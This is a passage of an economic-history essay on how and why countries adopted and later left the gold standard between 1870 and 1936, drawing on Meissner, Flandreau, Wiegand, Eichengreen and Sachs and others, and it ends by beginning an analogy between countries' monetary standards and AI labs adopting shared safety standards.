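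The United States is harder to fit into the chain. The Coinage Act of 12 February 1873 left the standard silver dollar off the list of coins the mint would strike for anyone who brought in metal, so the country would be on gold once it stopped using paper money. The act came seven months before the French limit, so it cannot have been a response to that. It was not a response to Germany either, because the bill had gone to Congress in April 1870, before Germany's war with France began. John Jay Knox, the Treasury official who drafted it, was tidying up the laws on the mint. He also expected, correctly, that new mines would make silver cheaper and that people would then bring it in to be coined.

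Hardly anyone outside Congress took much notice of the 1873 law at the time. A silver dollar contained more than a dollar's worth of silver, so for years it had been more profitable to sell the metal elsewhere than to have it coined. Samuel Hooper, who managed the bill in the House, said openly that it would put the country on gold. By 1876 silver was cheap enough to be worth coining, but when mine owners brought it to the mint, they learned that the mint could no longer accept it. The law later became known as the "Crime of 1873".

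The law had only settled which metal the dollar would return to. The dollar was still a paper currency, and the government did not start exchanging it for gold until 1879, when most of the country's large trading partners in Europe were on gold or close to it. The United States had little old silver to sell, so its return to gold only added to the demand for gold and affected France differently from the German reform.

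The usual dates are below. Datasets differ by a year or more, partly because some use the year of the law and others the year when people could actually exchange notes for gold.

| Country | Earlier standard | Turn away from silver | Date given for gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Silver | July 1871 | 1872 (Meissner) or 1873 (Wiegand) |
| Denmark, Norway, Sweden | Silver | Late 1872 or early 1873 | 1873 (Wiegand) or 1874–75 (Meissner) |
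| Netherlands | Silver | Late 1872 or early 1873 | 1875 |
| France | Both metals | September 1873 | 1876 (IMF) or 1878 (Meissner) |
| Belgium, Italy, Switzerland | Both metals | January 1874 | 1878 (Meissner) |
| United States | Paper; both metals in law | February 1873 | 1879 |

The entries for France and its partners are the least certain. These countries kept their old silver five-franc pieces in use after they stopped making new ones, so they did not adopt gold on a single day. Meissner's date, 1878, is the year the Union negotiated the change.

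The one attempt to reverse all this before the decade ended came in 1878, when the US Congress, under pressure from silver interests, had the government call a conference in Paris to restore bimetallism. Germany refused to attend. France said it might return to silver if conditions were right, but it would not reopen its mint to silver until Germany promised to stop selling the metal. The Americans also wanted gold valued at 16 times its weight in silver and the French wanted 15½, a difference that would have drawn gold to the United States and silver to France. Meissner's simulation suggests that if the two countries had agreed on a ratio, they could just about have held the relative price of gold and silver steady, though any small shock might have ended the arrangement. They would have managed more easily if Flandreau's figures for the world's gold and silver are used. The conference ended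 without an agreement.

### Was gold bound to win?

In *An Essay of the Emergence of the International Gold Standard, 1870-80*, a working-paper version of his earlier study, Flandreau (2022) concludes that gold displaced silver through a failure to coordinate, in which each country's choice depended on what others had already done. He reached this conclusion after arguing against four other explanations. He used his model to reject structural causes, such as the flood of new silver, and free-riding among countries. He used historical evidence against the claims that gold was simply more convenient and that powerful interests wanted it. His conclusion differs from an older view that none of these decisions mattered much because gold would have displaced silver sooner or later. In *The Glitter of Gold*, Flandreau (2004) describes it as the conventional wisdom that Britain's economic predominance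 made the rise of gold inescapable.

Convenience alone does not seem to explain Germany's switch. Hoffmann had argued since 1828 that gold was more convenient, without persuading any government. By 1868 gold was no easier to carry, but France seemed to be running out of silver.

Soetbeer made a better argument in later years, insisting that France and Belgium had been about to abandon bimetallism in the late 1860s and that only the war had stopped them, so Germany had merely gone first. The French commission's vote for gold in 1869 supports this. But France had not acted on the vote, and the holders of Indian bonds, who stood to lose money if silver fell, did not expect France to do so. The French government also kept calling its limits of 1873 temporary, which is hard to explain if they completed an old plan.

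Even so, bimetallism might not have lasted indefinitely. Wiegand estimates that if France had kept it, gold would have made up less than a quarter of French coin by 1889, while Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States used gold alone. He warns that the model is less reliable so far from the years it was fitted to, but a French government in that position might well have abandoned bimetallism.

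Velde (2002), in *The Crime of 1873*, considers what would have happened if the United States had kept coining both metals at 16 to 1 after 1873 and other countries had acted as they did. The price ratio between the two metals would have stayed steady for about another twenty years. Gold would then have drained out of the United States, because more countries were adopting gold and their economies were growing fast. By 1903 the United States would have been on silver, along with China and almost no one else. Velde assumes that miners would have produced the same amounts of gold and silver at any price. This is doubtful over several decades, since a higher silver price would probably have encouraged more mining.

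The result also depends on what the large silver countries do. India, Austria-Hungary and Russia all left silver in the 1890s. If they stay on silver in the model, bimetallism lasts until 1913. India, at least, left because the price of silver was falling, and under Velde's assumptions it would not have fallen. India's decision is therefore poor evidence that gold would have won anyway.

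## How much of the spread came from trade links?

By the end of 1879 the United States and most of western Europe were on gold, but many other countries took much longer. According to Meissner's dates, Italy joined in 1884, Japan and Russia in 1897 and Mexico in 1905, while Spain and China had still not joined in 1913. France's decision to stop holding up the price of silver affected all of them, so it can't explain why some moved decades before others.

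Trade links might explain the spread if countries joined the gold standard once they traded heavily with others on it. But governments also hoped that joining would get them cheaper foreign loans, and some wanted to look like advanced nations. Many could not have exchanged their notes for gold even if they had wanted to.

### Nineteen countries and how long they waited

Meissner tested these explanations against one another with data on 19 countries from 1870 to 1913. Fourteen were in Europe, and the others were the United States, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Chile. A country is in the data while it uses silver, both metals or inconvertible paper, and leaves when it joins gold. The median date of joining was 1879. Austria-Hungary, Italy and Spain were off gold at the end of the period, though Italy had joined earlier and then dropped out.

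The study uses a duration model, the kind that medical researchers use to find out what lengthens or shortens patients' survival. In each year, a country that is still off gold has some chance of joining, and the model estimates how that chance depends on the country's circumstances at the time. The same results can be written as waiting times:

ln *T* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *T* is the number of years after 1870 that a country waits to adopt the gold standard, apart from chance variation. The *x*'s are circumstances such as trade or income, and the *b*'s are their estimated weights. One more unit of *x*₁ multiplies the wait by *e* to the power *b*₁.

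The weight on trade with gold countries is −0.087 for each 1 percent of GDP, so each extra point of trade goes with a wait about 8 percent shorter. The effect compounds, and eight points cut the wait in half. Suppose a silver country's trade with Germany equals 8 percent of its GDP and it would otherwise wait ten years. When Germany adopts gold, this becomes trade with a gold country, and the expected wait falls to five years even though the silver country itself hasn't changed.

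Each of the other explanations had its own measure:

| Explanation | Measure | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with gold countries | Exports and imports, as a percentage of GDP | About 8 percent shorter per point |
| Ties to the old standard | Trade with countries on the same metal, as a percentage of GDP | None found |
| Level of development | Output per person | Shorter in richer countries |
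| Sound banks and finances | Gold reserves, as a percentage of notes issued | About 7 percent shorter per point |
| Cheaper borrowing | Interest on government bonds, compared with Britain's | Shorter where interest was higher, on weak evidence |
| Need to borrow | Government deficit, as a percentage of GDP | Shorter where deficits were larger |
| Steadier exchange rates | Recent swings against gold currencies | None found |
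| Farmers in debt | Farm output, as a percentage of GDP | None found |
| Cost of selling silver | Silver reserves | None found |
| Following the crowd | Number of countries on gold | None found |

"None found" means that the estimate was too uncertain to tell from zero.

The trade measure is trade with gold countries as a percentage of GDP, whereas *s* in the earlier model was a share of a country's trade. A country might do 90 percent of its trade with gold countries and still gain little from joining them if it hardly traded at all. The measure averaged 18 percent in the data and ranged from less than 1 percent to 61 percent.

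Trade may not have been the largest influence on when countries adopted the gold standard. Meissner estimates that a typical difference in income (one standard deviation) brought adoption forward by almost seven years. His figures imply that typical differences in income and gold backing changed the wait at least as much as typical differences in trade did. In the version he published in 2005, he likewise names three influences: trade links, the wish for cheaper foreign loans and the level of development.

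The trade result held up in several checks. Leaving out any one country or using other historians' dates made little difference. Meissner also compared each country only with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as its location. An extra point of trade then raised the chance of joining in a given year by 0.8 percentage points, about the same as without this restriction. When he compared the countries' averages with one another, he found no relationship, though nineteen averages are too few to settle much. A country became more likely to join as its own trade with gold countries grew, but there is much weaker evidence that countries with close ties to the gold group joined before countries without them.

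Merchants' views at the time mostly support the trade explanation. In a French survey of 1868, merchants who traded with England wanted gold, while the east and south of France, which traded more with silver users such as the German states and Russia, apparently preferred silver. In the 1890s an Austrian commentator said that "he who would have dealings with others must speak their language", and thought western Europe had in effect made Austria-Hungary's decision for it.

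Meissner explains Germany's own switch largely by trade too, because its trade with Britain was almost as large as its trade with silver countries. This is hard to reconcile with the support for gold in Bavaria, which was far from any gold country. Trade with a gold country could even be a reason to leave gold. When the Netherlands moved to silver in 1847, the reason it gave was that every financial crisis in Britain drained gold from the Netherlands.

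### Partners or a crowd?

Meissner tested whether each country that joined the gold standard led others to join sooner, even those that hardly traded with it, by adding the number of countries on gold to the model. The estimated effect was small, and if the number had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large about three times in four. Trade with gold countries still shortened the wait before adoption, by about 9 percent per point. On this evidence, Germany's switch mattered to Norway because Germany was its main trading partner, and it would have mattered much less to a country that traded little with Germany.

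This is also the main statistical evidence against the prestige explanation. The political scientist Giulio Gallarotti, among others, has argued that governments saw gold as the money of advanced nations and wanted to join them. Meissner reasons that if such an ideology was spreading by itself, the number of countries already on gold should have predicted who joined next. But a government that wanted to look advanced would probably have looked to Britain, Germany and France rather than to the total number of members. Richer countries did join sooner, which might reflect prestige, better banks, or larger payments that were easier to make in gold.

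The effect of trade links is also hard to separate from the effect of the number of countries on gold, because each new member increases both that number and its partners' trade with gold countries. Meissner therefore replaced the measure of trade with gold countries with openness, a country's total trade relative to its GDP. If trade links matter, open economies should respond more strongly as gold spreads. The estimates leaned that way, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The study therefore supports the influence of trading partners more than that of the overall number of countries on gold, but it does not rule out that some countries adopted gold because many others had.

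Swings in the exchange rate made no difference, which is more surprising because steady rates were supposed to be the attraction of a shared standard. Meissner suggests that traders cared about the cost of protecting themselves, which did not depend much on how large the swings were. After the Civil War, for example, an American exporter earned pounds but owed paper dollars. When an order came in, he could borrow gold and sell it at once for paper dollars. If the paper dollar then rose against gold, his pounds would buy fewer paper dollars, but he would also need fewer to repay the gold. He paid interest and brokers' fees whether or not the rate moved.

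The results for farmers and for silver are less informative. Indebted farmers are supposed to have opposed gold because falling prices made their debts harder to repay. But few people in the early 1870s expected silver to become so cheap, and new gold discoveries made falling prices less of a worry in the late 1890s. Few countries in the data had large silver reserves, and Germany, which did, may have had good reason to sell early, as Soetbeer had urged.

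### Who could afford to join?

Countries with paper money adopted gold much later than the rest. None in Meissner's data did so before 1878, and their median date was 1896, against 1875 for countries whose money was convertible in 1870. A government that has to keep its notes convertible cannot go on printing them to cover its deficits. Before adopting gold, a country with paper money usually had to control its spending, build up a reserve and persuade people that it would keep its notes convertible.

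Several countries tried to adopt the gold standard before they were ready or took a long time to prepare. Greece tried in 1885, but a financial crisis forced it off the same year, and it did not succeed until 1910. In the 1880s, Argentina and Brazil had weakly regulated banks, and their cash-strapped governments interfered in the leading ones. Both countries had financial crises around 1890 and spent the next decade reforming their banks and rescheduling their debts before they could keep a promise to convert their currencies into gold.

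Meissner's statistics support this account less clearly than the histories do. Countries with more gold behind their notes joined sooner, but a government that has decided to join will buy gold first, so the reserves may be a result of the decision. Meissner writes in the working paper's abstract that large public debts led to later adoption. But debt has almost no effect in his main estimate that includes it, and delays adoption only when he leaves out other financial measures. Countries with larger deficits joined somewhat sooner. He takes this as a sign that heavy borrowers had more to gain from lower interest rates, but also finds hints that very large deficits caused delay.

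The gap of about twenty years between adoption by countries on paper money and adoption by the others is the better evidence. It also points to a limit on the effect of trade links, since a country whose trading partners had all joined the gold standard still needed the means to join.

### Spain and China

Spain gave up bimetallism in 1883 but did not adopt gold. According to Meissner, trade gave Spain more reason to join as its partners did, but its public finances were weak throughout the 1870s and 1880s. With Spain's figures for 1900–1913, his model predicts no switch in the near future, because neither its trade links nor its finances changed much. This is only weak support for the model, since Spain is one of the countries he used to estimate it. Spain's case also shows that a European country could stay off gold for decades, even though nearly all its neighbours were on it and being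 different presumably put it at some disadvantage.

China, which used silver, is not among the 19 countries. In 1904 an American commission urged it to adopt a gold unit, arguing that this would "increase decidedly both the import and export trade of China" and bring in foreign capital. The commission pointed to the growth of Russian and Japanese trade after those countries joined the gold standard. China stayed on silver, so the prospect of more trade was evidently not enough to persuade it to switch.

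Other countries could also trade with China without waiting for it to adopt gold. A. A. Low, an American who imported Chinese goods, told a US commission on silver in the 1870s that he wanted the United States to be on gold because he paid for his purchases in pounds, through London. Although he bought from a silver country, his trade gave him a reason to want the same standard as Britain, and China's own standard seems to have mattered less to him.

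### Cheaper loans

A country on gold had promised not to pay its foreign debts in depreciated money, so lenders might charge it less. Bordo and Rockoff (1996), in *The Gold Standard as a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval"*, compared being on gold to the seal that an American magazine gave to products it had tested. They studied nine countries that borrowed abroad between 1870 and 1914 and found that lenders charged considerably more to those with poor records of staying on gold. They thought the difference was large enough to explain why several of these countries tried so hard to stay on it.

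Ferguson and Schularick later challenged the view that lenders charged borrowers less for being on gold. Their paper, *The Thin Film of Gold*, used a much larger sample of almost sixty independent and colonial borrowers in London. The findings may differ because countries that stayed on gold also tended to have sound finances, and lenders may have been rewarding those.

Lenders also doubted that emerging economies would stay on gold. *Was the Classical Gold Standard Credible on the Periphery?*, by Mitchener and Weidenmier, measured the extra interest that investors wanted for the risk that a currency would lose value. This premium would have been zero if investors had fully believed a country would stay on gold. Five years after a typical emerging economy had joined the gold standard, it still averaged at least 2.2 percentage points.

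What governments expected, though, matters more than what they got in explaining why countries joined. Russian officials wanted cheaper loans, and the American commission suggested that China could hope for them too. In Meissner's main estimate, countries that paid higher interest joined sooner, which is consistent with their expecting gold to lower it. But this evidence is weak, and it gets weaker when he adds more measures to the model.

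A country that adopted gold could get cheaper loans even if none of its trading partners were on gold, because the reward came from lenders. Cheaper loans are therefore not a network effect in the way that cheaper trade is. For AI labs, a similar reward might come from investors.

### Japan's decision in 1897

Japan's parliament debated almost all of these arguments. The country had been on silver since 1885, and in 1893 the government set up a committee to consider the alternatives. Gold had little support on the committee, according to *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?* (Mitchener, Shizume and Weidenmier, 2008). Seven of the 15 members wanted to keep silver, six wanted to adopt gold at some point in the future and two preferred using both metals.

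Matsukata Masayoshi, the finance minister, went ahead regardless. China owed Japan an indemnity after losing the war of 1894–95, and Matsukata arranged for China to pay it in pounds in London, which gave Japan the means to buy gold. By 1897 he was also prime minister. The bill passed a committee of the lower house by 14 votes to 12 and became law in March.

Supporters made the network argument directly. Kawashima Atsushi, a legislator allied with Matsukata, said that Japan's main trading partners were on gold and that to compete with other countries "we must have the common world currency as others do". The published version of the study, Mitchener, Shizume and Weidenmier (2010), puts the gold countries' share of Japan's trade at nearly 60 percent by the late 1890s. Sakatani Yoshirō, a finance ministry official, seemed to argue more for following other countries' example. He noted that well-known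 silver countries had already moved to gold and said this showed the natural course for Japan.

Most of the business community disagreed, because having a different standard from gold countries had helped Japan's exports. As silver fell, Japanese goods became cheaper for customers in those countries. Shibusawa Eiichi, a leading industrialist, pointed out that exports to gold countries rose more than 260 percent between 1878 and 1893, while imports from them rose only 70 percent. Sharing a standard with trading partners lowered the costs of trade, but an exporter with a falling currency could gain more by keeping a different one.

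Joining the gold standard only partly met the Japanese government's hopes. Mitchener and colleagues followed a single Japanese bond that investors traded before and after the change. Its price in London fell from 105.5 in March 1897 to 97 in December, so the interest investors wanted had risen. An earlier study had found that the interest on Japan's debt fell by about 2 percentage points when it joined, but that study combined figures for an old bond that Japan was about to repay with those for a new 50-year one. When Japan offered a large new loan in London in 1899, investors there bought less than a tenth of it.

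Japan's trade grew after it joined the gold standard. Mitchener and colleagues attribute part of this to lower transaction costs, but the largest gains seem to have been with countries still on silver. Silver's long fall slowed at about the time Japan joined, and gold then lost value against silver, which made Japanese goods cheaper in silver countries. A network effect would mainly have increased trade with gold countries, so some of the increase was due to lucky timing.

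Schiltz, in *Money on the road to empire*, rejects both trade and cheaper loans as the main reason for Japan's decision to adopt gold. Japan had a bank to manage exchange-rate risk for its traders, and Matsukata strongly opposed relying on foreign capital until 1896. Schiltz argues that Japan's leaders wanted the status of a great power and worried that foreigners would not lend to them in yen. He also argues that Japan's trade moved towards gold countries after 1894 largely because of government policy during a military build-up. If so, the 60 percent share was partly a result of the same ambitions that led Japan to gold, rather than an outside pressure.

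### Did joining gold increase trade?

Economists usually estimate the gold standard's effect on trade with a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They check whether pairs of countries on gold traded more than the model predicts. In earlier work, Meissner and Ernesto López-Córdova found that such pairs traded at least 30 percent more. Mitchener and colleagues, summarising that research and a similar study, give a range of 50 to 100 percent.

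These gains look very large next to the savings that Meissner describes, which were mostly brokers' fees and the cost of covering exchange risk. The gains probably include some reverse causation, since countries that already traded heavily with gold countries were the most likely to join. Colonies partly avoid this problem because their rulers chose the standard for them. Research on Asian colonies still found a large increase in trade after a move to gold.

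Esteves and Ploeckl, in *Gold and Trade*, tried to separate the effect of trade on monetary standards from the effect of standards on trade. They simulated how trade links and standards changed together in 42 countries from the 1850s to the First World War. Like Meissner, they found that trade links strongly influenced which standard a country chose. They also found that sharing a standard did not in itself make two countries more likely to trade. Their model records only whether a trade link existed, so a shared standard could still have increased trade between countries that already traded. These preliminary results support the claim that trade spread the gold standard more than the claim that the gold standard created trade.

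### Linked decisions

Meissner's study has the same problem of cause and effect, because joining gold may have increased a country's trade with gold countries. As a check, he predicted this trade from each country's population, its average distance from gold countries and whether it bordered one, and used the predictions in place of the real figures. The effect shrank from about 8 percent per point to about 3 percent, and became so uncertain that chance alone would produce one as large about seven times in ten. Meissner notes that this method is less precise and that a formal test found no sign of bias in his main result. The predictions are also not fully independent of the spread of gold, because a country's average distance from gold countries changes when its neighbours join.

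Some of the nineteen countries also made their decisions jointly. Denmark, Norway and Sweden chose gold together at a meeting in 1872 so that none would have to break with the others. Belgium and Switzerland moved with France because of the Latin Monetary Union. At the Paris conference of 1867, the Swiss delegate had said his country preferred gold but its choice depended on France's. Cases like these are good evidence that partners mattered, but a statistical model that counts them separately will make its results look more certain than they should. Missing data reduce the sample further, since only 140 of the 402 yearly observations had every figure needed for the main estimate.

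Esteves and Ploeckl add that most of the large European economies joined within a few years of one another. This makes it hard to tell whether they were responding to their partners or to something that affected all of them at once, such as the falling price of silver.

The estimate also comes from a single episode, which began when the French link was about to fail. If Meissner's data had covered 1850 to 1870, when few countries followed Britain, trade with gold countries would probably have seemed to matter very little. He concludes that the start of the spread depended on a few historical events, and that trade and finance largely determined its path afterwards. But he gives Britain much of the credit for the world settling on gold rather than silver.

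## What did joining gold cost, and how hard was it to leave?

Prices fell for about twenty years after 1873 in countries on the gold standard. Germany, the United States and several of their trading partners wanted gold for their currencies within the same few years, while the mines were producing less of it than in the 1850s. Gold therefore became more valuable. Since each country's law fixed the price of gold in marks, dollars or pounds, its value could rise only if other prices fell.

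### Who paid for the fall in prices

In 1869, John Prince Smith, the German economist who had warned of isolation on silver, also predicted that prices would fall. In a passage that Wiegand quotes, he reasoned that if Germany adopted gold, the existing stock of gold would have to pay for German goods as well as British and French ones, leaving less for each purchase. German wholesale prices fell by almost 30 percent between 1872 and 1879, though part of this only reversed the boom that followed the war with France. American prices fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1873 to 1896, according to figures that Velde cites, which adds up to about a third.

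Falling prices hurt debtors and helped creditors. At that rate, an American who borrowed $1,000 in 1873 and repaid it in 1896 gave up goods that would have cost nearly $1,500 when the loan began. New loans were expensive too. If a business borrowed at 4 percent while its prices fell by 1.7 percent a year, it paid a real interest rate of about 5.7 percent. According to the IMF article, these higher real rates held back profits and investment, and quarrels between debtors and creditors made politics bitter.

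The people who lost from joining the gold standard were mostly rural. Officer lists farmers, landowners and miners among the groups that wanted rising prices, and bankers, manufacturers, merchants and city people among those that wanted stable money.

The shortage of gold may not have been the main cause of farmers' hardship. In *When Globalization Unravels*, James (2026) reviews a history that blames the end of bimetallism, and points instead to steamships, which brought cheap grain to distant markets. The cheap grain would have hurt farmers under any monetary standard, while factory workers gained from cheaper food.

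Steamships also served the silver countries, though, and prices there rose relative to those in gold countries. India even had inflation. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall was due to gold, because some of the difference came from silver getting cheaper. But prices in the gold countries began to rise in the late 1890s, when large amounts of South African gold were reaching them and shipping had presumably not become more expensive. Cheaper transport probably explains much of the fall in farm prices, but the supply of gold better explains why prices in general stopped falling when they did.

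### Germany's slump

Germany's slump began with a financial crash. The Vienna stock market collapsed in May 1873, and in October the failure of a recently founded German bank, the Quistorp'sche Vereinsbank, set off a fall in share prices and more bankruptcies. Historians have disagreed about how bad the slump was, because Germany has no reliable national accounts for those years.

Wiegand (2025), in *Financial Boom and Bust in the 19th Century*, avoided this problem by extracting the movement common to records such as coal output, beer production, freight and marriages. He found five consecutive years of below-normal activity, a weak recovery in the early 1880s and another downturn from 1884 to 1887. The slump was at least twice as severe as any later recession before 1914, and was Germany's worst peacetime crisis until the Great Depression.

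Wiegand also estimated that finance and money together made the boom of 1871–73 bigger, deepened the slump of 1874–79 and slowed the recovery until well into the 1880s. This estimate doesn't separate the effects of the crash from those of the gold shortage, because it combines share prices and bank lending with wholesale prices. When he tried sorting the data into two groups, financial forces seemed to have done more to drive the boom, and monetary forces seemed to have deepened the slump. But he considers this too uncertain to present as a result, because some data fit both groups. A fall in house prices, for example, is part of the general fall in prices, but it also reduces the value of the property that banks hold as security.

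The Vienna crash came four months before France limited its silver coinage, so the scramble for gold that followed the limit cannot have caused the crash. Monetary policy had fed the boom, however, because the German government spent its new gold coins while the old silver was still in circulation. Wiegand also notes that Germany's boom in the 1850s did not end in a long slump. One possible reason is that money stayed plentiful afterwards, though industry was also smaller then and there had been less speculation in property. The shortage of gold is therefore more likely to explain why the slump after the Vienna crash lasted so long than why it began.

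Voters blamed the liberals, who had designed the currency reform. Rudolf Delbrück, who had run it, lost his post in 1876, but Germany stayed on gold.

### Would two metals have been better?

Flandreau and Oppers each found that France could have kept using both metals as money after 1873. Wiegand concludes from their work and his own that the fall in prices was at least partly avoidable. Using two metals also spreads risk. If gold and silver each make up half the value of the world's coin, and new mines increase the stock of gold by 20 percent, the total rises by only 10 percent, so prices should move less than they would if all money were gold.

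In *The Crime of 1873* (1990), Milton Friedman considered what would have happened if the United States had kept coining silver, and concluded that dropping it was "a mistake that had highly adverse consequences". In his model, the country would in effect have used silver. American demand would have supported the price of silver and left more gold for other countries, and American prices would have stayed roughly stable apart from some inflation in the 1890s. Velde repeated the exercise with a different model and also found steadier prices in the 1880s, but in his model American prices almost doubled within a decade once gold had drained out of the country early in the twentieth century.

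By contrast, Velde and Weber's *A Model of Bimetallism* (2000) found that once an economy had settled into one system or the other, people were better off with a single metal than under any form of bimetallism. Wiegand's summary of the reason is that people also want gold and silver for things like jewellery, and a mint that fixes the ratio between the two metals distorts their prices in these other uses. An earlier version (Weber and Velde, 1998) nevertheless found that bimetallism could make overall prices much steadier, depending on how far changes in the supply of the two metals offset each other.

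This is a fair argument against the view that two metals are always better than one, but it has little bearing on the 1870s. It compares two settled systems and leaves out the cost of moving between them, which Germans and Americans were complaining about. The model also treats the economy as a single typical household, so nobody owes anyone money, and falling prices can't make debtors poorer and creditors richer.

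So it's uncertain whether gold was the worse standard in the long run, but there is a fairly strong case that the switch did avoidable harm. Each government chose a standard only for itself, mainly with its exchange rates and credit in mind, and none ever chose between a world on gold and a world on both metals. Much of the fall in prices caused by a country's gold purchases happened in other countries. A standard can spread this way even if all its users would have preferred another.

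### The cost of leaving alone

Falling prices gave countries a reason to leave gold, but a country that left alone would have lost the steady exchange rates it had joined for. In the simple model of network effects, suppose that steady exchange rates with every trading partner are worth 10 a year and that a country does 90 percent of its trade with gold countries. Being on gold is then worth 9 a year. If falling prices have raised the cost from 4 to 7, the country is still 2 better off on gold than if it left alone. If all its partners went back to both metals with it, it would gain 10 at the old cost of 4, which would leave it 6 better off. It would therefore join a general return to both metals, but it would not go first.

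A country that left gold would most directly lose its stable exchange rate. The gold points kept the dollar within a narrow band against the pound, and in practice it usually stayed well inside. Officer explains that when a currency weakened towards the edge of its band, speculators bought it because they trusted the government to keep it convertible into gold and expected the rate to recover. Leaving gold would end both the band and this buying.

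A country could lose gold just because people suspected it might leave the standard. In the early and mid-1890s, supporters of silver were strong enough in American politics that people doubted the dollar would stay on gold and rushed to withdraw gold from the Treasury. In 1895 and again in 1896, the Treasury needed a group of bankers to help stop the outflow.

Leaving also broke the many contracts that promised payment in gold, and a government with foreign debts in gold needed more of its own weaker currency to pay them. Lenders might then charge it more interest, although the evidence that being on gold made loans cheaper is mixed. The damage to a country's reputation depended on why it left. People accepted a government suspending gold payments during a war, as Britain did in 1797, so long as it later returned to gold at the old price.

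These costs did not keep every country on gold. Britain, France, Germany and the United States all stayed on it from 1879 to 1914, but by Officer's dates, Portugal left in 1891, Italy in 1894 and Chile in 1898, only three years after joining. Gold had greater drawbacks and smaller benefits for poorer countries. They often depended on exports of crops or minerals, whose prices could fall suddenly, and a cheaper currency would have helped them keep selling. Foreign loans were also less reliable in Latin America and Asia than in the British dominions.

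### Attempts to bring silver back

A general return to silver required an agreement, and governments tried three times to reach one. After the conference of 1878 failed, partly because Germany stayed away, German opinion began to change. In 1880 a young scholar, Otto Arendt, published a book blaming the German reform for the fall in silver's price, and proposed a treaty in which Germany, France and the United States would restore silver as money. Several prominent economists supported the proposal, as did Wilhelm von Kardorff, who led one of the conservative parties.

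Bismarck let a German delegation attend the next conference, in 1881. But Wiegand reports that Bismarck's cabinet agreed with Ludwig Bamberger, the banker who had pressed for gold, that no country could rely on a currency treaty. German participation achieved nothing, and a third conference failed in 1892.

Each failure made the next attempt harder. By 1890 silver had lost about 40 percent of its value against gold, so a country that reopened its mint at the old ratio would have paid about two-thirds more than the market price for silver. If it acted alone, dealers would have brought it silver and taken away its gold. Several countries acting together might have pushed the price back up, but fewer were left to take part as Austria-Hungary, India and Russia gave up silver in the 1890s. In Friedman's view, it was too late to undo the damage by 1896, when William Jennings Bryan ran for US president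 on a promise to coin silver freely again.

The pressure for silver faded when prices began to rise. A prospector had found gold in the Witwatersrand region of South Africa in 1886, and the mines there eventually produced more than those of California and Australia. Countries also learned to manage with less gold. Officer notes that in eleven major countries, the money supply more than tripled between 1885 and 1913, while the share of it made up of metal fell by more than half. According to the IMF article, the prosperity of these years led people to associate gold with sound management.

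### Suspension and return

The war that broke out in August 1914 ended the system within weeks. People rushed to get their money out of pounds. Almost half the foreign currency that governments and central banks held as reserves was in pounds, but the Bank of England had only 3 percent of the gold they held. Britain postponed payments and obstructed gold exports, though it never formally suspended convertibility. Almost every other gold country took similar steps in 1914 or 1915, and the United States did so in 1917. None of them left alone, so none gave up a working system of steady exchange rates by leaving.

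Most countries returned to gold in the 1920s. Many felt bound to restore the old gold price, as governments had done after earlier wars. According to Officer, Britain did so in 1925 even though its prices were about 10 percent too high relative to its trading partners' prices. This hurt its exports. France, after serious inflation, chose a much lower gold value for the franc.

By the end of 1928, all four leading countries were back on gold, but the new system was weaker than the old one. Governments now cared more about unemployment, so people were less sure that governments would put gold first. Many central banks also held pounds or dollars in place of gold, and would want to exchange them for gold if they began to doubt either currency.

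### September 1931

The crisis began in the spring of 1931 with a run on Austria's largest bank. It spread to Germany, which restricted foreign-exchange dealings in July, and then to Britain. The Bank of England lost much of its reserves, and Britain left gold in September. Sweden, Finland and Egypt left the same year, as did India, whose government was under British control. The United States stayed on gold until 1933. France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Italy and Poland, known as the gold bloc, had all left by the end of 1936.

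Some of these countries were forced out as investors moved their money elsewhere. But according to *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Sachs, 1984), many of those that followed Britain in the next few months chose to leave. In the simple model, suppose a country does 65 percent of its trade with gold countries, including 30 percent with Britain. When Britain leaves, the share drops to 35 percent, below the 40 percent that makes gold worthwhile. Staying had also become more expensive because the pound fell sharply, making British goods cheaper than those of countries still on gold.

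Britain's departure from gold in 1931 mattered far more than its example had before 1870, when the French link let other countries ignore that example. Once Britain had left, nothing kept the pound steady against gold, so its partners had to choose between the pound and gold. The Depression also gave them a strong reason to want more control over money and interest rates.

Each exit then put pressure on the countries that remained. Eichengreen and Sachs describe how, whenever a weak currency fell, investors picked out the next one likely to fall. Central banks that no longer trusted one another's currencies exchanged them for gold. This increased demand for gold and pushed prices down further in the countries still on the gold standard, much as the scramble of the 1870s had done, but this time it drove countries out.

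### Did leaving pay?

Eichengreen and Sachs compared ten European countries in 1929 and 1935. For each one they measured how much of its gold value the currency had kept and how far industrial production had recovered, with 1929 set at 100 in both cases. The line that best fits the ten points is:

production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency in 1935

The equation predicts that a country that had kept its currency's full gold value would have production about 15 percent below its 1929 level. For Britain, where the pound had fallen to 59 percent of its gold value, it predicts production about 13 percent above. France, Belgium and the Netherlands were still below their 1929 production, whereas Britain and the Scandinavian countries, which had left gold early, had grown much faster. The equation accounts for how far a currency fell but not for when the country left gold, though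 the two are related. Belgium, for example, did not devalue until 1935 and had little time to benefit.

Ten countries are a small sample, and economic recovery might have affected exchange rates as well as being affected by them. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case. The countries whose currencies fell furthest also tended to have lower real wages, more exports and larger cuts in interest rates, which is how devaluation should help. The case that leaving gold helped these countries is therefore good, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Eichengreen and Sachs also argue that a country's willingness to leave depended largely on its experience in the 1920s. The French remembered inflation and would not consider devaluing before 1936, while Britain, which had worked hard to restore the old gold price, hardly discussed going back once it had left.

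Countries that devalued benefited partly at their neighbours' expense. They tended to gain gold, which in the study's model means that they took more demand from other countries than they gave back. Eichengreen and Sachs think that everyone could have benefited if all the countries had devalued together and increased their money supplies to match. Instead they left gold one at a time, and *Relaxing the External Constraint*, a later study of the same period, found that this made exchange rates more variable and harder to predict. For the countries that left early, the loss of steady rates still seems to have been smaller than the gain from being free of gold during a depression.

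## Do rival labs gain from matching each other as trading countries did?

A network effect drew countries onto the gold standard and later kept many of them on it. A safety standard could spread the same way if a lab gains more from a safeguard when its rivals have it too. Economists developed the theory of such choices in the 1980s, mostly with competing technologies in mind.

### How standards take hold

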